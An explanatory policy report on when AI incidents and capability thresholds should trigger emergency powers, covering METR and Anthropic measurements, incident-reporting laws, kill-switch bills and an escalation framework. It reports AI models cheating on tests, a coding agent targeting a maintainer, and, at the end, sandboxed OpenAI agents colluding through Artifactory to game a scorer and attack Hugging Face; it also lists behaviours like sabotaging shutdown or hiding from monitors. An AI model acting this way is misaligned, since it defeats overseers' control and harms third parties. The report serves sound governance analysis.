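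None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the work, so METR's usual rule makes sense for a threshold about research. But finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and testers want to measure that skill when the threshold is about hacking. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data from several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

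METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far more capable than existing ones. That was reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the scores. A long-term trend is also least reliable when progress suddenly speeds up, which is when an emergency plan would be needed most.

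### Two measures of automated research

Automated AI research poses a different problem, because different measures of it give different impressions. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At that level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the top level, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured.

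Five days later, the system card for Opus 5.5 reported that Anthropic's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, which is the company's threshold.

Both statements can be true, because one is about who does the work and the other is about how fast the company advances. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 26 of them and finishes that part instantly. The project still takes 74 days, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast (100 ÷ 74), well short of double. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if the tasks it leads are not the ones holding the project up.

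Each measure has weaknesses as a trigger. Anthropic based its estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work on Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The pace of AI development is closer to what people fear, but using it as a trigger requires choosing a normal pace for comparison and separating the effect of AI from that of more computing power or new ideas.

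METR tried to measure this in an 11-week inquiry at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain.

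At 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, or about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation with the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so it is possible but unproven that AI has caused a doubling and crossed the threshold.

People who know these numbers well still disagree about what they mean. In his commentary on the inquiry, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. He promised a report on that "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown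 Calls* (2026).

Measurement is hard partly because the baseline may be unrepresentative. Infobae reports that METR warned progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A trigger based on staff estimates would have gone off long before one based on the pace of progress.

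Any measure and number that officials picked as a threshold would be contentious. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, an account of a December 2025 meeting of 76 experts, records the view that AI already helps to improve AI and that how much it helps is a matter of degree. Any limit on that help would therefore look arbitrary.

### Tests that wear out and models nobody watches

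Tests also go out of date. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI (2026) finds that models take only months to master tests whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years. Once a model scores close to 100%, the test no longer shows how much more the model can do.

When a model outgrows the tests for a threshold, its developer has to rely on other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines how Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk from automated research. Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small and the questions were coarse. Earlier research by METR had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated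 answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found at the company later that year.

Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and Somani and colleagues point out that people can also use and modify open models with little oversight. A developer that publishes a model's weights can test the version it releases, but not the versions that others make by adding training or tools. It also has no record of what people ask those versions to do. The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Stanford HAI put the gap at only 3.3% in March 2026.

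Most published results come from developers, who have a lot to lose if a model crosses a threshold. They may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a release, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was examining it. Without falsifying anything, a company could get a reassuring result by choosing the novices, harness, marking rules and baseline in its own favour, and each of those choices can be defensible.

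### Who has to prove what

One remedy is to change the burden of proof, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra on suspicion alone. For example, the biology trial's results for mid-2025 models would not activate a plan that requires testers to show that AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The same results would activate a plan that takes effect unless testers can rule out a doubling, because the interval for a typical task extends to 2.62.

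A "cannot rule out" rule also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because they must prove their system is safe and the wide intervals from small trials make that harder. If others must instead prove that the system is dangerous, the developer benefits when nobody runs a good trial. Some experts at the December 2025 meeting had a similar concern about psychological manipulation, where harm is slow and hard to trace. They argued that industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" could prevent anyone from ever acting.

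The rule might keep the plan active all the time. When a test becomes too easy for models, nobody can use it to rule anything out, so almost every new model would meet the condition. Someone also has to decide how much doubt to accept. Using a 95% standard, Hong and colleagues could rule out a tripling of success at a typical task but not a doubling, and a stricter standard would have ruled out less.

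Planners can add a safety margin by setting the trigger below the capability level that worries them, so that a test that underestimates the model still activates it. Nuclear engineers can choose a sensible margin because they know how accurate their instruments are. In AI testing, a different harness changed Astra's score by 37 percentage points, and different marking rules changed Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold. A margin wide enough to cover such errors would also activate the trigger for many harmless models.

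Wide margins also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin for Opus 5.5's safeguards against hacking, and said it was still working to make them flag fewer harmless requests.

Outside evaluators reduce the temptation to choose favourable tests, if they get enough access. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days to test it on five tasks. METR stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The system card describes the outside findings as "consistent" with Anthropic's conclusion about research. A hurried reader could easily mistake that for independent confirmation that the model was below the threshold.

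The 11-week inquiry gave METR much more evidence, including staff interviews and data on unreleased models. Without it, METR would have estimated a slower pace. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that rivals could use them to go faster, which would increase the danger. METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

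This conflict is less serious for an emergency plan than for a public report, because the official who activates the plan needs to see the evidence but the public and rival companies do not. Evaluators would need a legal right to show it to that official. METR has acknowledged that OpenAI could have legally blocked it from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, and that nobody should treat its work as formal oversight. Anthropic's draft bill, which sets a 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent danger, would give them some of the legal authority they lack.

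Planners can also combine several indicators, which helps most when the indicators have different weaknesses. In the biology trial, results on the 22 smaller steps showed progress that the completion rate did not. But if several tests all use easily checked tasks, they may be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

Indicators will also disagree, as Anthropic's did in September, and a developer that decides afterwards which one counts can pick the most convenient. Nuclear operators avoid this with a written rule based on how many barriers have failed. An AI plan could require a briefing for ministers when any one indicator crosses its threshold, and more disruptive action when two do, provided someone outside the company measured at least one of them. Officials would still have to choose a threshold for each indicator, but they could do so before a company's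 release date depended on their choice.

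## Which AI incidents already set off duties or powers in law?

Legislators have avoided many of these measurement problems by attaching legal duties to events. A company can report a death without first settling which harness or baseline to use. But most of these duties only require the company to tell an authority what happened. The authority needs separate powers to restrict the model, and these often have their own conditions.

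| Rules | Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the authority may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk to life | Review the report and pass it on |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Review the report and pass it on |
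| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incident | The developer, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Demand information, test the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | Cybersecurity incident in the top three of four severity levels | Most online services, to the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours | Investigate; under separate rules, order an AI service to suspend operation |

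### California's four kinds of incident

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is injured or dies as a result;
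- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model injures or kills a person;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as theft or murder. Some papers treat 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as the law's threshold for an incident,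 but those figures are part of the definition of a catastrophic risk.

The figures therefore apply directly only to harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. One injury is enough if someone has stolen the weights or the developer has lost control of the model. Deception by the model counts even if no one is injured, but the developer must judge whether the deception made a catastrophe on that scale more likely.

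The distinction matters most when the damage is purely financial. Suppose a model evaded its developer's control and destroyed property worth $900 million without hurting or deceiving anyone. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report because the loss was below $1 billion and nobody was injured. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could give the state some warning before an incident.

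California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, to review AI developers' reports. The office or the state's Attorney General may forward the reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. But SB 53 doesn't give the office a way to start an emergency response for AI, and neither it nor the Attorney General can use the law to order a developer to restrict a model.

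The Attorney General can ask a court to fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

### New York's shorter deadline

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines critical safety incidents almost word for word as California does. The main difference is New York's 72-hour deadline.

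New York also defines more carefully when its 72 hours start. They run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but the law does not explain what counts as discovery.

The RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming a main contact and two backups for questions from government, so an official would know whom to call during an incident. The act doesn't specify what happens if nobody answers, whereas Vancouver's rules for smoke alarms do.

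A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This ban depends only on the filing, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The penalty for failing to report an incident can be far higher, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

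The New York office may write further rules, including rules on what developers must disclose after an incident. It could use them to ask for the information an emergency planner would need, but the Act does not give it the power to shut down a model.

### Europe's reports and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

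- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so a single death can be enough.

The code of practice replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Zhang and colleagues cite the two shortest, which are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other kinds of serious harm. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

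Companies have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, presumably because a breach can spread while the company investigates. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt. Under California's law, a developer would not have to report the same theft until it had led to an injury or death. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to delay a report while they consult lawyers.

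Besides receiving reports, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers and test their models. It can request that a developer comply with the Act, or reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

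None of these powers depends on a serious incident. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the Commission can then test the model. So in principle the Commission could act on a dangerous capability before anyone had used it.

After a serious incident, the Act allows the Commission to impose restrictions "where necessary and appropriate" but does not oblige it to. This leaves the Commission about as much discretion as WHO's Director-General has. That discretion is useful for incidents nobody foresaw, but it also means that neither the company reporting an incident nor a hospital or power company that depends on the model can know what the Commission will do next.

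### China's four levels

China has added AI to an emergency planning system it built for other disasters. According to Zhang and colleagues, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security among the areas that require monitoring and prevention. The listing doesn't set a condition for declaring an AI emergency.

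TC260, a national standards committee, issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It gives companies practical advice on preparing for and handling incidents. Because it is only guidance, ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

The guide takes its ten categories of incident from a 2023 national standard for cybersecurity:

- malicious software;
- attacks on a network;
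- leaks, theft or tampering with data;
- illegal or harmful content;
- equipment failure;
- operations that break the rules;
- security weaknesses that somebody could exploit;
- abnormal behaviour, such as unusual traffic;
- events beyond anyone's control, such as natural disasters;
- anything else.

Zhang and colleagues note that these cover AI-generated cyberattacks and hidden backdoors in a model. Loss of control has no category of its own, although that same month TC260 added a principle of preventing it to a separate AI safety framework. A company whose model escaped its control would have to classify the incident by what the model did, perhaps as a network attack, or use the last category.

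The standard grades each incident as particularly major, major, relatively major or ordinary. The grade depends on how important the affected system is, how badly the incident disrupts its work, and how much it harms society. An hour-long failure of a payment network would therefore rank above an equally long failure of a chatbot that writes poems.

These criteria leave a lot to judgement. The government's rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, use the same four levels and add numbers. An incident reaches a level if it meets any one of several conditions, including these two:

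| Level | People whose personal data leaked | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | More than 100 million | More than 100 million yuan (about $14 million) |
| Major | More than 10 million | More than 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | More than 1 million | More than 5 million yuan |
| Ordinary | Fewer | Less |

The threshold for China's highest incident level is about one seventieth of the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. A low threshold suits a rule that only requires a report. Most companies that provide online services have four hours to report an incident at the relatively major level or above, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. But these rules cover only harm to networks, data and the services that run on them, so a company would not have to report under these rules that its chatbot had helped someone make a poison.

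### China's four phases

TC260's guide divides a company's work into the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law.

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** The company invests in preparing for emergencies before one occurs.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It watches the service continuously. The guide recommends automated monitoring of what users type and what the model produces.
3. **Response and rescue.** It acts quickly to deal with an emergency once it has identified one.
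4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** It assesses how well its response worked.

These phases cover the whole incident, including its aftermath, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely leave to companies' own frameworks. But the phases describe only what the company should do, so a ministry still needs its own trigger for deciding when the company can no longer manage alone.

Under China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, regulators may suspend an AI service when its provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. This power depends on a violation, not on which of the four severity levels an incident reaches. An accident might therefore be classed as particularly major but not trigger the power, because the provider had followed every rule.

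### What US federal agencies have published

The United States has no general federal law requiring developers to report AI incidents. The government's AI Action Plan asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST staff presented their early thinking at a workshop on 14 May 2026, in slides titled *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

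One proposal divides AI incidents into two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks the AI system, for instance by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The proposal's examples range from an AI system helping with a biological weapon to a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

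The working definitions treat near misses differently. An attack on an AI system counts as an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system or its data, so an attempted theft stopped at the last moment would still count. An AI-induced incident counts only once the AI has "caused harm". If NIST kept that wording, an agent's failed attack might not count.

Raunak and Cihon don't specify how much harm should trigger a response or name an agency to start one. They were still asking whether existing guidance was enough. NIST planned to update its advice on attacks against AI and to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

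In October 2026 NIST published further guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance covers incidents during the training and testing of "superintelligence", the term a presidential order tells agencies to use for AI. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes ten practices in five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

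An organisation that follows the guidance isolates affected systems, cancels the passwords and keys that an intruder could use, and looks for the root cause instead of only fixing the exploited flaw. Before returning to normal work, it records its decisions and the remaining risks. It also notifies everyone affected and meets any existing duties to inform the government.

iXBT's account mentions no activation threshold, and it describes the document as a checklist of existing practices. The instruction to isolate affected systems "during an incident" is useful to engineers who already know they have one. It would not have helped the European officials who spent their simulations debating whether they were facing a crisis.

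The federal government may still have other ways to restrict a model. Two members of Congress said in a statement that the Commerce Department used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*). If their account is right, the department acted on the models' capabilities without waiting for an incident. But export controls regulate who abroad can obtain a technology, so they are a poor tool for stopping a model that is misbehaving inside its developer's own data centre.

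### Shutdown bills in Congress

Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

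The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the conditions. Some concern harm and require at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from AI conduct that nobody intended. Others concern behaviour alone:

- sabotaging an instruction to shut down;
- hiding capabilities or actions from monitoring systems;
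- changing its own safety restrictions without permission;
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights;
- ignoring instructions in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure;
- pursuing a goal that its developer never intended.

The behavioural conditions would let the government act on a near miss. Most describe something investigators could look for in a system's records. The last condition is much broader and, read literally, might be met somewhere almost every day. A model that cheats on a test to get a higher score is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in this way.

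The bill sets tighter limits on the emergency order than on what can trigger it. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials might begin by telling the company to disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the model's weights and records. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

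The bill covers only AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a dangerous model from a small laboratory.

A second House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would have to show that a catastrophe was close, as they would under Anthropic's draft bill, which uses SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, they could instead point to an AI system that had sabotaged its own shutdown.

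A bill of 23 September from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A summary quoted by WLRN defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate people. A regulator would need evaluations to enforce this red line.

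None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. Democrats won both houses of Congress in that month's elections, and a campaigner quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) wants the new Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Before the elections, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority.

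### Shutdown proposals in Britain

Most British proposals have been amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. They could challenge an order in the High Court.

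Sobel's amendment also included conditions for ending an emergency response, which many AI proposals leave out. After an incident, a data centre would have to fix the problem and start monitoring for new incidents before it could resume work.

In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. His version required a threat to national security, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

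The government rejected the idea that month, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection is good when the model runs on American servers, since an attacker in another country could keep using it against British targets, but it is much weaker when the model runs in a British data centre. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed Sobel's amendment, said the power would help if someone used British data centres for cyberattacks.

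Sobel introduced a separate bill in September to ban "artificial superintelligence". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition, which covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. Ministers would monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such a system, meaning the resources that could help someone build it. Precursors would give ministers an earlier warning sign, since a system that already fits the definition might be able to defeat an order to switch it off. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says this one is unlikely to make much progress without the government's support.

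In October, the British government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a power could provide the independent assessments that officials in the European simulations lacked. Testing a model held on foreign servers would still depend on cooperation from the company or its home government.

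## Would these criteria have caught the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

The laws described so far specify when a company must report an AI incident, but not when the incident has become too big for one country to handle. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) proposed a procedure for deciding this and tried it on ten incidents. They finished in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they could not have designed the procedure to fit that attack.

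### Eight questions in a fixed order

The researchers chose eight criteria from 27 candidates, which they drew from AI law, incident databases and older fields such as public health and finance. An assessor works through the eight until one settles the case. Escalating an incident means calling for an international response, while an alert only offers other countries information or support.

| Question | Result |
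|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | If not, discard; if the evidence is weak, keep the case open and gather more |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Some laws leave out military systems, but this framework excludes none |
| 3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation? | If so, escalate |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | If so, add up the harm from all the related incidents |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | If it reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale, escalate |
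| 6. Has harm occurred in several countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if it has already harmed several countries, if containing it needs action abroad or if the spreading harm is irreversible; otherwise raise an alert |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Was it a near miss that other AI systems could repeat? | If so, raise an alert; if not, discard |

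Three conditions lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has proved harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier, and nobody has confirmed that the danger is under control;
- the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

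These conditions work like the WHO's list of four diseases that countries must always report. The third condition is the strictest because it is met whenever the developer cannot show that it still has control, even if no assessor has proved that control was lost.

The question about patterns covers harm that looks minor when each case is viewed alone. Incidents count as related if they share a cause and happen within a set window. The window is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as two products built on the same faulty model, and about 60 days for a shared pattern of use, such as companion chatbots. It is about 90 days when models from different companies independently develop the same bad behaviour. A single company can reliably match only the technical causes, since it cannot see its rivals' incidents. Matching the other two kinds would require a central body with access to every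 company's data.

The assessor judges severity using ten categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy or democratic norms. The scale is meant to cover the wide range between the EU's undefined term "serious" and the high thresholds in California's SB 53.

To judge whether damage is permanent, the assessor asks whether anyone can halt the process, regain control of the system, and restore the models, the data, and what society has lost, such as public trust. The assessor scores each answer from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent), and the first decision is based on the worst score that the early evidence allows. The researchers borrow this rule from environmental economics. Keeping options open is valuable while the consequences are uncertain, and an official who downgrades an incident too early may permanently lose some of them.

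A near miss qualifies only if it would both have reached level 4 or 5 if nobody had averted it and involved a failure that could plausibly affect other developers' systems or other countries.

A complete trigger would also specify which institution decides and what powers it uses. The researchers leave both open, so "escalate" does not yet lead to a named action by a named body.

### What happened to the ten incidents

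| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Users of several companies' chatbots showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, with reports of deaths | Escalate |
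| Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites linked to the GRU planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
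| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody confirmed that AI was involved | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The result of five escalations in ten cases can't be used to estimate how often real incidents would escalate, because the researchers chose some of the cases to test a particular question. They included the ricin plot to test a possible weapons near miss in which AI's role was unclear, and the Israeli systems to test a military exclusion. Nine of the cases have entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, though the two Russian cases share one. For each incident, the researchers also changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result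 would change.

The researchers judged the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. The Israeli case drops out at the second question only if the assessor excludes its domain, but the framework excludes no domain. Under the first question, assessors should keep a case open while the evidence about AI is incomplete, so another team might have waited for the investigation into the ricin plot. In the school shooting, the researchers reasoned that AI had been a possible means of detection, not a cause.

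A walkthrough like this is good at revealing questions that nobody can answer with the available facts, but it cannot show that the answers are right. Gomez and colleagues had no independent panel to check their answers against, unlike the researchers who tested WHO's outbreak flowchart, and they recommend exercises with outside participants as the next step. Three of the five escalations also involved manipulation or psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues say existing severity scales lack adequate categories for these harms, so those three results depend heavily on the assessors' judgement.

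### Four weaknesses in the current rules

The walkthroughs were more useful for finding faults in existing law. One fault is that many rules apply only after harm is confirmed. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but cannot see an attack that the thief carries out months later in another country. The victims may not know that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", and add that developers, who see most hazards first, have the least incentive to report them. They propose the three conditions for immediate escalation as a remedy.

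Thresholds also tend to apply to **each incident separately**. SB 53 counts the casualties or damage from "a single incident", so a thousand small harms with the same cause might never reach its thresholds. EU rules for banks avoid this by adding together computer failures that have the same cause and happen within six months. Better information sharing between AI companies would still miss some incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, which had left no sign in any developer's systems. Officials would need to set up a way in advance for such people to report what they find.

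A third problem is **legal wording that nobody can test quickly**. One kind of serious incident under the EU's AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A court might need years to decide whether one has occurred, but the person on duty has only hours. The EU's rules for banks again offer a model, with thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest choosing measurable proxies before an incident. These would have to supplement the legal test, since a purely numerical rule could miss a serious breach that affected few people.

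The last weakness is that the criteria treat **continuous harm as an event**. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single day marks the start of such an incident, so nothing triggers a deadline that runs from its discovery.

Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm that is triggered when a rate changes abnormally. Suppose a company finds that 50 in every 100,000 of its users show signs of a crisis each week. It might have to report if the rate rose above 60 and stayed there for four weeks. A rate works better than a raw count, which would rise whenever the service became more popular.

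Before anyone could set a sensible alarm threshold, companies would have to agree on categories and then measure continuously. If one company counts any mention of despair and another counts only explicit plans for suicide, nobody can compare their rates or add them together. Current disclosures are only occasional snapshots. Public databases hold too few incidents to establish what is normal, and the developers hold most of the conversations, so without common categories each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

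An alarm that responds only to change would also miss a chatbot that harmed people at a steady rate from its first day, because any starting level of harm counts as acceptable. Regulators would need an absolute limit as well, and Gomez and Machado call for a decision on what baseline is acceptable.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to attack software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

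Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. Many had received impossible tasks, because the flaw in question did not allow an attack. They worked together to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

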